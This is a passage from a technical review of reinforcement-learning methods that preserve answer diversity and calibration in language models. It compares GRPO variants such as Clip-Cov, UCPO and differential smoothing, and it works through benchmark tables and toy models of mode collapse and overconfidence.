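Rounding errors can cancel this effect. Training software often stores log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the ratio of new to old probability too high on average. Good tokens then reach the upper limit too soon and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late, the reverse of what DAPO is designed to do. When they calculated the ratios in full precision and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. They suggest that rounding caused some of the collapses reported earlier.

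### Accuracy and pass@k under different remedies

Jin and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, applying every method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Except where noted in the table, each method updated the model four times on every batch of samples. The mathematics columns average five benchmarks, and "other tasks" averages programming and instruction following. Accuracy is the average over 64 samples per problem.

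| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | Pass@64, mathematics | Pass@64, other tasks | Token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% | not given |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% | 0.018 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% | 0.118 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% | 0.539 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% | 0.309 |
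| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% | 0.197 |
| Token-level entropy bonus | 45.5% | 71.0% | 50.7% | 0.017 |
| Lower weight on positive advantages | 45.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 0.187 |

The trained models differ little in mathematical accuracy, even though their entropies differ thirtyfold. Their pass@64 scores differ more. Clip-Cov scored 4.6 points higher than GRPO on average and led on four of the five benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it scored 95.8% against 90.8%. Differences of about a point mean little, because one AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points.

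The token-level bonus increases the advantage of sampled tokens at positions where the model is uncertain. It reinforces whichever token the model chose there, so it doesn't directly reward staying uncertain. In this comparison, it slightly increased accuracy but left entropy and pass@64 a little lower than GRPO did.

Updating only once per batch gave most of the improvement in pass@64 without entropy control. This agrees with Petrenko and colleagues' results on AppWorld. Their best model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained with corrected precision and fresh samples for every update, but without explicit entropy control. It completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Repeated updates on the same samples seem to cause much of the collapse that entropy regularization has to counteract.

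On the other tasks, every trained model was more accurate on average than the untrained model but had a lower pass@64. Most of the methods that kept more entropy than GRPO also lost more coverage than GRPO on these tasks. High average entropy evidently doesn't protect coverage on tasks left out of training.

### Constant entropy in image models

Flow-based image models are the clearest case of variety disappearing while entropy stays the same. They turn random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. At each step, a network sets the mean of a normal distribution, and a fixed schedule sets its spread. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its spread, so training the network can't change the entropy of any step.

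A one-step model shows how the outputs can still become more alike. Suppose the model starts from +1 or −1 with equal probability, multiplies the number by 5, and adds a little noise. Its outputs cluster around 5 and −5. If training makes it produce 5 plus noise from either starting point, one cluster disappears, but the entropy of the step given the starting point stays the same, because it depends only on the noise, which the network can't change. An entropy bonus on that step would therefore have no effect.

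Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that, after reinforcement learning, an image model gave similar-looking pictures for the same portrait or living-room prompt, even though its policy entropy stayed constant. They replaced policy entropy with "perceptual entropy", which measures spread in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. Adding this measure to the reward improved the balance between quality and diversity on two base models.

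The curve R = −a exp(H) + b also fitted their results when H was perceptual entropy. This suggests that the curve describes how reward and concentration tend to change together during training, whatever form the concentration takes. If so, we can learn little from it about token entropy in particular.

### Different wording, same method

In a language model, an entropy bonus can reward varied wording instead of varied methods. In the earlier example of a 100-token solution, the first token determines the method. If the model stops using two of three equally common methods, the entropy of the whole solution falls by ln 3, or 1.10. Raising the entropy of each of the other 99 tokens from 0.30 to 0.32 adds 1.98, so the bonus would be larger for the model that has lost two methods.

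### Entropy among right and wrong answers

Entropy also includes variety among errors. Yu and colleagues separate the parts exactly. If a is the policy's accuracy and h(a) is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, then:

H = h(a) + a H_right + (1 − a) H_wrong

For the starting policy on the quadratic, the three terms are 0.67, 0.36 and 0.38. About a quarter of the total comes from variety among correct approaches. For complete texts, H_right splits into the entropy of the method and the entropy of the wording given the method.

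Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for one pass through 8,000 problems, using six versions of GRPO. "Methods kept" in the table is the effective number of correct methods as a percentage of its value before training. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, and pass@64 is measured on MATH-500. EP-GRPO and GTPO are two other variants that use entropy to adjust the updates.

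| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Pass@64, 3B | Methods kept, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Pass@64, 7B | Methods kept, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 24.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 28.6% | not given | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
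| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Clip-Cov ended the 3B run with one of the lowest entropies, yet it had the highest accuracy and kept 96% of the effective number of methods. DAPO clips asymmetrically to preserve entropy, but it kept slightly fewer methods than GRPO at both sizes. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training. GTPO still reached 71.0% on MATH-500 at 7B, compared with 71.8% for GRPO, but it had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes.

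Models that kept more solution methods tended to have a higher pass@64. The evidence is limited, because it comes from six trained models at one size and five at the other, with one random seed. Yu and colleagues did check their grouping of solutions into methods against human judgments.

Wrong outputs had higher token-level entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. This was still true in every model when right and wrong outputs to the same questions were compared, which controls for problem difficulty, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. High average entropy may therefore come largely from errors.

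The covariance formula nevertheless predicted total entropy well. It gave the correct direction for 42 of 44 changes between successive checkpoints, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. It can predict that entropy will fall, but not whether the model will lose errors, alternative wordings or alternative methods.

### What an entropy bonus can be expected to do

An entropy bonus can keep training from stalling and leave a model easier to train on another task. It may also raise pass@k, although in Jin and colleagues' comparison the adaptive bonus raised it by only 2.5 points in mathematics and left accuracy almost unchanged. In the toy policy, a bonus makes equally good methods equally likely because each method is a single output, but this result doesn't hold for a language model whose bonus applies to tokens.

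The first difficulty is choosing the coefficient. In Cui and colleagues' trials, a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. The error threshold is a likely reason, because above it most of the probability moves to errors. Petrenko and colleagues add that a fixed coefficient can't adapt as entropy changes during training. Their adaptive method doubles the coefficient when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above, which controls the amount of entropy but not its source.

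*PAEC* (2026) similarly criticizes bonuses that apply equally to all tokens, because they don't determine where the model should be uncertain. But restricting the bonus to supposedly important tokens risks neglecting useful alternatives that the excluded positions may also contain. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated without a trend. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful learning.

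More selective entropy control can also fail. In Yu and colleagues' 7B run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's responses grew until they reached the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Most groups of samples were then entirely wrong and gave no reward signal, so the model couldn't recover. Tracking entropy alone wouldn't have identified the problem, so Yu and colleagues recommend also tracking response length, the variation in rewards and the number of correct methods.

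## Rewards and training methods that keep several answers alive

In negative frequency-dependent selection, a type gains fitness as it becomes rarer. Many flowering plants, for example, reject pollen that carries one of their own variants of a particular gene, so pollen with a rare variant can fertilize more of the plants it reaches. A declining variant therefore starts to spread again, and a single population can keep dozens of variants.

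Two types both persist if each has the higher fitness when it is rare. The plain policy gradient instead favors common correct answers over rare ones, because it multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. An entropy bonus favors rare answers, but it helps rare errors as much as rare correct answers. Several newer methods are more selective about which outputs benefit from being rare, and by how much.

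### Dividing the reward by the probability

In the simplest case, output i has a fitness of r(i)/p(i), and no reward is negative. The average fitness is Σ p(j) r(j)/p(j). The probabilities cancel, which leaves the sum of all the rewards, R = Σ r(j). The replicator equation becomes:

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [r(i)/p(i) − R] = r(i) − R p(i)

Each share moves toward r(i)/R, so the shares settle in proportion to reward. By time t, a share's distance from r(i)/R has shrunk by a factor of exp(−R t). In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and start at 60%, 30% and 10%. After one unit of time they have 13%, 33% and 54%, and they settle at 0%, 33% and 67%. With ordinary rewards, C would approach 100%.

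The right-hand side also equals R [r(i)/R − p(i)]. This is the mutation term from the selection-mutation equation, with R as the mutation rate and the target as the source of new types. Dividing by the probability therefore replaces selection with a steady flow toward a chosen distribution.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls the method inverse probability scaling and proves that a softmax policy trained by the plain policy gradient converges to the same target. Under the plain gradient, the logit rather than the probability changes at the rate r(i) − R p(i), so rare answers recover more slowly. If two answers both earn 1 and one has fallen to 0.001%, it returns to 1% after about 0.01 units of time under the natural gradient and 3.5 under the plain one.

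Under a reward-proportional target, a poor answer keeps some probability whenever its reward is above zero. If one good answer earns 1 and 90 poor ones earn 0.1 each, the good answer ends up with only 10% of the probability. The target also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Adding 1 to every reward makes no difference to ordinary training, but here it would change the shares of a right output with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0 from 100% and 0% to 67% and 33%. Grading errors can also shift probability to wrong answers. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, 300 possible wrong answers together get as much probability as three right ones.

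The method is also noisy. An output with a probability of 1% and a reward of 1 contributes 100 when the model samples it and nothing otherwise. The contribution averages 1, as intended, but has a standard deviation of about 10.

### Counting answers within a group

To apply the idea to GRPO, the paper estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the group. It divides the reward by this frequency, or by a minimum value if the frequency is lower, and then runs GRPO as usual.

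In the eight-sample step on the quadratic, two samples factored correctly and one used the formula. Their frequencies are 0.25 and 0.125, so the rewards become 4 for each factoring sample and 8 for the formula sample. After GRPO's standardization, the logit rises by 0.18 for factoring and 0.27 for the formula, compared with 0.32 and 0.16 under ordinary GRPO. The logit for completing the square still doesn't change because no sample used it.

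Finite groups weaken the protection for rare answers. An answer receives its full scaled reward if it appears in the group at all. An answer with a 1% probability appears in only 8% of groups of eight, so on average it gets 8% of the reward that exact scaling would give it.

The example also assumes that the software can recognize when two samples use the same method. If it compares complete texts, nearly every sample is unique and has a frequency of 1/8, so the rewards are multiplied by eight and the standardization cancels the change. If it compares only final answers, all three methods count as one answer, and nothing preserves their relative proportions.

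The main experiments avoid this problem by using HypoSpace, a benchmark for which a program can list every valid answer. The tasks are to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that fit a view from above, and logical expressions that fit a set of inputs and outputs. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B and measured what share of the valid answers it produced over many samples, averaging the results over five runs.

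| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains on a direct measure of variety, but their size depends on the settings. For causal graphs, the researchers tried 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, and recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, which is the headline figure. With groups of four, the method barely improved on GRPO.

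The paper also reports a test on drug design, in which a model proposes molecules and a program scores them. On one task, the method found 1,580 molecules scoring above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT, a standard algorithm. But GX-Chen and colleagues obtained 1,614 with REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold. The setups may differ, but a weak baseline could explain much of the apparent gain.

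*Beyond Mode Collapse* uses a similar target without dividing by frequency. It assigns probabilities to the sampled outputs in proportion to their rewards and trains the policy to match those probabilities. On hard optimization problems, its solutions scored 43.9% for quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. These scores don't measure how many different solutions the method keeps.

### The uniform-correct policy and the entropy bonus

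Lochab and colleagues propose a stricter target, the uniform-correct policy, which gives every correct output the same probability and wrong outputs none. They favor it partly because it is robust. If a change in conditions makes one of the three methods for the quadratic unusable, a policy that uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time could lose 60% of its correct answers, while a uniform policy would lose a third. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case.

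Their second argument is a theorem that the uniform-correct policy exactly maximizes average reward plus an entropy bonus of weight tau, whenever tau is positive but small enough. This is incorrect, because the optimum makes each output's probability proportional to exp(r(i)/tau). Correct outputs are equally likely, as claimed, but each wrong output is still exp(−1/tau) times as likely as a correct one. This ratio is positive for every positive tau and reaches zero only in the limit as tau approaches zero.

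The theorem's proof uses an incorrect bound on entropy. Lochab and colleagues assume that moving a small probability e from wrong outputs to correct ones changes entropy by at most a constant times e. No such constant exists near zero probability, because giving probability e to an output that had none raises entropy by roughly e ln(1/e), and ln(1/e) grows without limit as e shrinks. Giving a small enough probability to wrong outputs therefore always raises the entropy bonus by more than it lowers the reward.

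The mistake hardly matters in a small example with three correct outputs, 17 wrong ones and a tau of 0.1, where the wrong outputs have a total probability of 0.03%. But a language model can produce an enormous number of wrong texts, which together could have most of the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using a general entropy bonus to reach the uniform-correct policy, and Lochab and colleagues found that such a bonus gave small and inconsistent gains in practice.

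### Uniform-correct policy optimization

Their own method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), applies the pressure for uniformity only to correct outputs. If a is the policy's accuracy, q is the distribution among correct outputs and u is the uniform distribution over them, the objective is:

ln a − lambda KL(u, q)

The first term is highest when every output is correct, and the second is highest when all correct outputs are equally likely. The uniform-correct policy is therefore the exact optimum for any positive lambda. When lambda is 1, the objective equals the average of ln p(i) over the correct outputs, plus a constant. Inverse probability scaling with rewards of 1 and 0 maximizes the same quantity.

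For two correct outputs, A and B, the plain gradient of this objective changes ln[p(A)/p(B)] at the rate:

(1 − lambda − a) [q(A) − q(B)]

The more common answer keeps gaining until accuracy exceeds 1 − lambda, which is 80% when lambda is 0.2. The rarer answer then starts to catch up.

The training algorithm doesn't follow this gradient exactly. It keeps GRPO's total advantage for the correct samples in a group but divides it differently. Each of the n correct samples gets a weight of:

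(1 − lambda)/n + lambda v(i) / Σ v(j)

Here v(i) is inversely proportional to the probability the model assigns to the sample. In the eight-sample step with a lambda of 0.5, the logit rises by 0.28 for factoring and 0.20 for the formula. The gap is smaller than under GRPO, but factoring still becomes more likely relative to the formula.

With exact averages, the more common answer pulls ahead at 1 − lambda times its rate under GRPO. This rate can fall to zero but can't become negative. In the original objective, raising one answer's probability also pushes down the other logits, and it pushes down those of the most common answers most, which lets rare answers catch up. In GRPO, the negative advantages of the wrong samples cancel that effect. If every sample in a group is correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and there is nothing to redistribute. In the toy policy, the algorithm therefore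 slows mode collapse but doesn't reverse it.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass@64. The first two models are versions of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8%, 74.8% | 47.4%, 79.7% | 34.1%, 68.4% |
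| Entropy bonus in the objective | 41.6%, 75.0% | 48.0%, 81.7% | 31.4%, 69.0% |
| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1%, 75.5% | 46.4%, 83.1% | 32.1%, 72.4% |
| Training on pass@k | 35.1%, 77.9% | 42.7%, 79.9% | 28.8%, 71.1% |
| UCPO | 39.7%, 78.3% | 47.6%, 83.3% | 33.9%, 73.2% |

UCPO has the highest pass@64 for all three models, between 3.5 and 4.8 points above GRPO. It leads the best alternative by less than a point on each model, and one or two AIME problems could reverse that lead. It has a clearer advantage in preserving pass@1, which it does better than most methods with a similar pass@64, although its pass@1 on the smallest model is two points below GRPO's.

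They also measured variety among correct solutions by the share of each solution's mathematical expressions that don't appear in the others. The average was 0.215 for UCPO, 0.182 for GRPO and 0.154 for the entropy bonus in the objective. This supports the view that a general bonus often increases the wrong kind of variety. But the measure can count two ways of writing the same derivation as different.

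### Differential smoothing

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, treat correct and wrong outputs in opposite ways. In their analysis, a correct output receives a bonus of −g ln p_ref(i), which is larger for outputs that are rare under the reference model. A wrong output receives a penalty of the same form, h ln p_ref(i), which is also larger for rare outputs. With a KL penalty of weight beta, the optimum makes p(i) proportional to:

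p_ref(i)^(1 − g/beta) exp(1/beta) for correct outputs

p_ref(i)^(1 + h/beta) for wrong outputs

If g is half of beta, a 9-to-1 ratio between two correct outputs becomes 3 to 1. If g equals beta, the two become equally likely, and if g is larger, the originally rarer one becomes the more likely of the two. Among wrong outputs, probability concentrates on the common errors, but the total probability of wrong outputs falls because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

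Gai and colleagues describe a "reinforcement bias", in which ordinary KL-penalized training raises each correct output's probability by an amount proportional to its starting value. Under the formula, this leaves the proportions among correct outputs unchanged, so in their model the collapse in diversity has to come from a second effect, which they call selection bias. Rare correct outputs are less likely to appear in the training sample, so they are less likely to earn any reward.

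In practice, they add the bonus or penalty to GRPO's advantage and use the probability under the policy that produced the samples, not the reference model. The bonus then makes a correct output fitter as it becomes rarer. Unlike UCPO's redistribution, it still works when every sample in a group is correct. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium in the toy policy is the uniform-correct policy itself, because wrong outputs get no benefit from being rare.

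The bonus depends on text length, because a text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Gai and colleagues used a g of 0.03 on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. With that value, a correct solution with a log-probability of −30 would get a bonus of 0.9, and another twice as long, with a log-probability of −60, would get 1.8. The difference of 0.9 is almost as large as the advantage of a correct answer when half the group is correct. The bonus therefore favors long or oddly worded solutions even when their method is common.

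On Countdown, pass@k improved by about four points over GRPO at every k tested. On mathematics benchmarks, the gains were 0.2 to 2.9 points for pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points for pass@64. Gai and colleagues also compared both methods with the untrained model at much larger k. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | −3.8 |
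| Differential smoothing | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO eventually fell below the untrained model, while differential smoothing stayed above it. In this comparison GRPO was slightly ahead at k = 64, so differential smoothing wasn't better at every k. Versions that modified only correct outputs or only wrong ones did worse than the full method, which suggests that each part helps.

Gai and colleagues also found that a general entropy bonus raised pass@8 on two puzzles with many solutions and lowered it on two tasks with few. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because variety is more useful when there are more correct answers to find.

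### Rescaling rewards around a common answer

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the KL-penalized optimum gives every good output the same probability. They call an output good if its reward reaches a chosen threshold. From the good outputs in a batch, they pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor, z. Each good output i then receives the reward:

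r(z) + beta [ln p_ref(z) − ln p_ref(i)]

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels p_ref(i), so all good outputs get the same probability as the anchor. Outputs below the threshold keep their usual rewards.

The changes to the rewards can be small. In the quadratic example, with the starting policy as the reference and a beta of 0.1, factoring is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the formula gets 1.07 and completing the square gets 1.18. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer are 1.8 times higher than without the rescaling, because the rarer methods become as likely as the anchor. With exact averages and full training, variety therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

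But training may stop long before it reaches this optimum. If beta is 0.001, completing the square earns a bonus of only 0.002, far too small to counteract the early amplification of factoring. The method needs a larger beta or very long training. It also ignores quality differences above the threshold, so an answer that barely qualifies ends up as likely as the best one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-3B to write either "1" or "2", with equal rewards for both. All but one of the runs with ordinary rewards collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which had the higher probability under the reference model. With rescaled rewards, many runs produced the two answers almost equally often.

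They present collapse as the result of correctly optimizing the objective, but this experiment suggests that it can also come from sampling noise that is then amplified. With equal rewards, the KL-penalized optimum keeps the reference model's proportions, so reaching that optimum can't explain the runs that ended with only "2".

In a test on creative requests, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a learned reward model. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the version with rescaled rewards and a forward KL penalty an average score of 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. That version averaged 4.62 functionally distinct responses, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the difference in variety is suggestive but uncertain. Variety in meaning, measured separately, was the same as for GRPO and lower than for the untrained model.

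### Equal shares for texts or for methods

UCPO, reward rescaling and differential smoothing all work with the probability of a complete text. If they made all correct texts equally likely, a solution method with more wordings would get more probability, as in the predicted equality under DPO. If factoring and the quadratic formula each had 100 acceptable wordings, and completing the square had 10,000 because its derivation is longer, the policy would complete the square 98% of the time.

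*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* addresses this by penalizing similarity. A function called a kernel, k(i,j), gives the similarity between outputs i and j. The training objective subtracts a multiple of the average similarity between two random outputs, which lowers the fitness of output i by:

c Σ k(i,j) p(j)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* recommends counting similarity only between correct outputs, so that training doesn't reward a variety of errors.

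If the kernel is 1 for two solutions that use the same method and 0 otherwise, a solution's penalty is c times the total share of its method. If c is 0.5, factoring at 60% loses 0.30 in fitness and completing the square at 10% loses 0.05. Equally good methods settle at equal shares, however many wordings each has. The kernel can also reflect partial similarity. If factoring and the quadratic formula have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and none to completing the square, they settle at 29% each and completing the square settles at 43%.

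Unlike a logarithmic bonus, the penalty gives a very rare method almost no further benefit for becoming rarer, because the method already avoids nearly all of the penalty. Such a method can survive alongside a common one only if the common method's penalty is larger than its reward advantage. The penalty must also stay below the reward for being correct, or wrong outputs become fitter than right ones. The remaining difficulty is building a kernel that measures similarity in method rather than wording.

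Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, instead use an objective that explicitly encourages diverse outputs, which rewards can do by scoring a set of outputs together. To see why such rewards favor rare methods, suppose that a set of n samples earns one point for each different correct method it contains. The expected score is Σ [1 − (1 − p(i))^n], where the sum runs over correct methods. Its derivative gives the fitness of method i:

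n [1 − p(i)]^(n − 1)

With sets of eight, this is 0.01 for a method with a probability of 60% and 3.8 for one with a probability of 10%. Only the first copy of a method adds a point to the score, and a set is more likely to already contain a common method than a rare one.

By contrast, a pass@k reward gives a set of answers one point if any of them is correct. All correct methods on a prompt then have the same fitness, so the plain policy gradient would still amplify the most common correct method. Training on pass@k mainly gives more weight to hard prompts, which may help explain why it raised pass@64 but lowered pass@1 in Lochab and colleagues' comparison.

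Hamid and colleagues adapted PPO to their objective and tested it on navigation tasks in grid worlds and on a test of algorithmic creativity. The trained policies solved more of the environments and had substantially higher pass@k.

### Averaging weights and evolution strategies

Dang and colleagues recover variety without changing the reward by averaging the parameters of a fine-tuned model with those of an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. In their experiments with supervised fine-tuning, this restored most of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. Starting reinforcement learning from the averaged model then gave better results with less data.

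Averaging parameters resembles a seed bank, in which seeds from earlier generations lie dormant in the soil and later reintroduce lost variants. In the toy policy, averaging the parameters means averaging the logits. In the earlier example, the plain policy gradient changed the probabilities of answer A, answer B and errors from 30%, 20% and 50% to 82%, 17% and 1%. Averaging the logits from before and after training gives 66%, 25% and 9%, which restores some of B's share but also brings back errors. The improvement in pass@1 must therefore come from something the toy policy leaves out, such as the way features combine in a network.

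Evolution strategies compare many randomly altered copies of a model instead of comparing one model's outputs. They add different noise to each copy's parameters, score the copies on a task, and move the original model toward the changes that scored well. Each step ends with one model, so the method doesn't maintain a varied population, despite its name.

When the noise is small and the score is average reward, the expected update in evolution strategies is proportional to the ordinary gradient of average reward. In the toy policy, this is the plain policy gradient, so evolution strategies would also amplify the more common of two equally good answers. With larger noise, the algorithm favors parameters that still score well after random changes, so its results could differ from GRPO's. Any difference would come from the search through parameters rather than from a benefit to rare answers.

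### How the methods compare

The table gives changes from GRPO in percentage points, except for weight averaging, where the comparison is with the final fine-tuned model.

| Method | What counts as a different answer | What the method balances | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | A different outcome, as identified by a program | Shares in proportion to reward | not given | not given |
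| UCPO | A different text | Equal shares for correct texts | −2.0 to +0.2 | +3.5 to +4.8 (k = 64) |
| Differential smoothing | A different text | Reward against rarity, for correct texts only | +0.2 to +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.7 (k = 64) |
| Reward rescaling | A different text | Equal shares for texts above a threshold | not given | not given |
| Similarity penalty | Set by the kernel | Reward against similarity to other correct outputs | not given | not given |
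| Polychromic objectives | Set by the diversity measure | Success and variety | not given | higher |
| Weight averaging | No distinction | Earlier and later parameters | higher | higher |

The ranges for UCPO and differential smoothing come from different models and training data, so they don't show which method is better. Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with five other ways of preserving diversity, but not with differential smoothing, inverse probability scaling or reward rescaling. A fair test would train the same model with each of the four methods separately and count the correct solution strategies that remain.

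## Why selection for correct answers distorts confidence

A model's answers may vary because several are right or because the evidence doesn't settle which one is right. In the second case, if a model gives one diagnosis in 70% of its samples and another in 30%, a user can take the split as an estimate of how likely each diagnosis is. Rewarding correct answers removes this information, because expected reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier diagnosis.

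### Three meanings of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model that is always 100% confident but right only 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40.

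Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to obtain a confidence:

- Answer probability comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer.
- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct.

If a model replies immediately with a single letter, answer probability and agreement are the same apart from sampling noise. They differ when the model reasons first. Suppose 70% of its chains of reasoning end at A and 30% at B. Agreement is 70%, but each chain contains its conclusion before the model gives the final letter, so the probability of that letter is close to 100% whether it is A or B. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance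 in Decision-Making LLMs* and concluded that the answer token merely extracts a decision from the reasoning. Stated confidence differs from both measures, because a reward for correct answers doesn't act on it directly.

### An answer that is right 70% of the time

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the prompts in a group, so it must use the same probabilities, p(A) and p(B), for all of them. Answer A is right on 70% of the prompts and answer B on the other 30%.

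Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use log-loss, which penalizes the model by −ln p for the probability p it gave to the correct answer. If q(i) is the fraction of prompts on which answer i is right, minimizing the average loss means maximizing Σ q(i) ln p(i). Apart from a constant, this objective is a forward KL penalty toward q with a weight of 1, so its natural gradient is the mutation term with q as the source of new types:

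dp(i)/dt = p(i) [q(i)/p(i) − 1] = q(i) − p(i)

Each answer's probability moves toward how often that answer is right, so A settles at 70%. The plain gradient also stops there.

Now suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so the replicator equation gives:

dp(A)/dt = 0.4 p(A) p(B)

This is positive until B has disappeared. A KL penalty changes little, even if the reference model is perfectly calibrated. With the penalty, the equilibrium odds of A against B are the reference odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by exp(0.4/beta), which is 127 to 1 when beta is 0.1.

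| Training signal | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.7/p(A) | 0.3/p(B) | 70% |
| Reward for correctness | 0.7 | 0.3 | 100% |
| The same reward with a KL penalty, beta = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.1 ln(p(A)/0.7) | 0.3 − 0.1 ln(p(B)/0.3) | 99.2% |

Log-loss produces negative frequency-dependent selection, in which an answer's fitness rises as it becomes rarer. When the policy gives A 90% of the time, A's fitness is 0.78 and B's is 3, so B recovers. This happens because the training examples come from the data, where B is the right answer 30% of the time however rarely the policy gives it. Under the correctness reward alone, A's fitness is 0.7 and B's is 0.3 at every mixture, so nothing halts A's rise. A KL penalty does depend on frequency, but only logarithmically, and its weight, beta, is usually small. Keeping A at or below 75% would take a beta of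 about 1.6.

Here, the plain policy gradient's bias toward common answers affects the time taken but not the outcome. A goes from 70% to 99% in about 9 units of time under the natural gradient and 131 under the plain one.

Ma and colleagues argue that, without entropy regularization, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single output. That is true in this example because A earns strictly more than B. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, so a collapse onto one of them must result from how training proceeds.

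Collapsing onto A raises single-sample accuracy. A policy that gives A 70% of the time is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of prompts, while one that always gives A is right on 70%. But a user who draws many samples from the calibrated policy and takes the most common answer also gets 70%, and can still see from the samples how uncertain the policy is.

This assumes the model can't tell the prompts apart. If training teaches it to distinguish them, it can be right every time, and then 100% confidence is calibrated. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration on problems the model learns to solve while making it overconfident on the rest.

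### When temperature can undo the distortion

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds, ln[p(A)/p(B)], by T. The log-odds are 4.85 at the KL-penalized optimum above and 0.85 for a calibrated policy, so a temperature of 5.7 restores A to 70%.

The same temperature has to work for other prompts too. Suppose that in a second group, A is right 90% of the time. The penalized optimum for that group has log-odds of 10.2, and a temperature of 5.7 lowers A's probability to 86%, close to the correct 90%. In a group where A is right 60% of the time, the same temperature gives 60%. Training adds (2q − 1)/beta to the log-odds, where q is A's accuracy. One temperature works fairly well because this amount is roughly proportional to the calibrated log-odds unless q is near 0 or 1.

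The distortion is harder to correct after long training with the plain policy gradient and no penalty. After 1,000 units of time from a calibrated start, A's probability is 99.87% in the 70% group and 99.94% in the 90% group. A temperature of 7.9 brings the first group back to 70% but lowers the second to 72%. Late in training, doubling the reward gap adds only about 0.69 to the log-odds, so almost none of the original difference in confidence between the groups remains.

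Changing the temperature also can't correct a wrong answer that is more probable than the right one, because it never changes their order. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), higher temperatures reduced an overconfident Gemma model's calibration error on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect but corrected none of its wrong answers.

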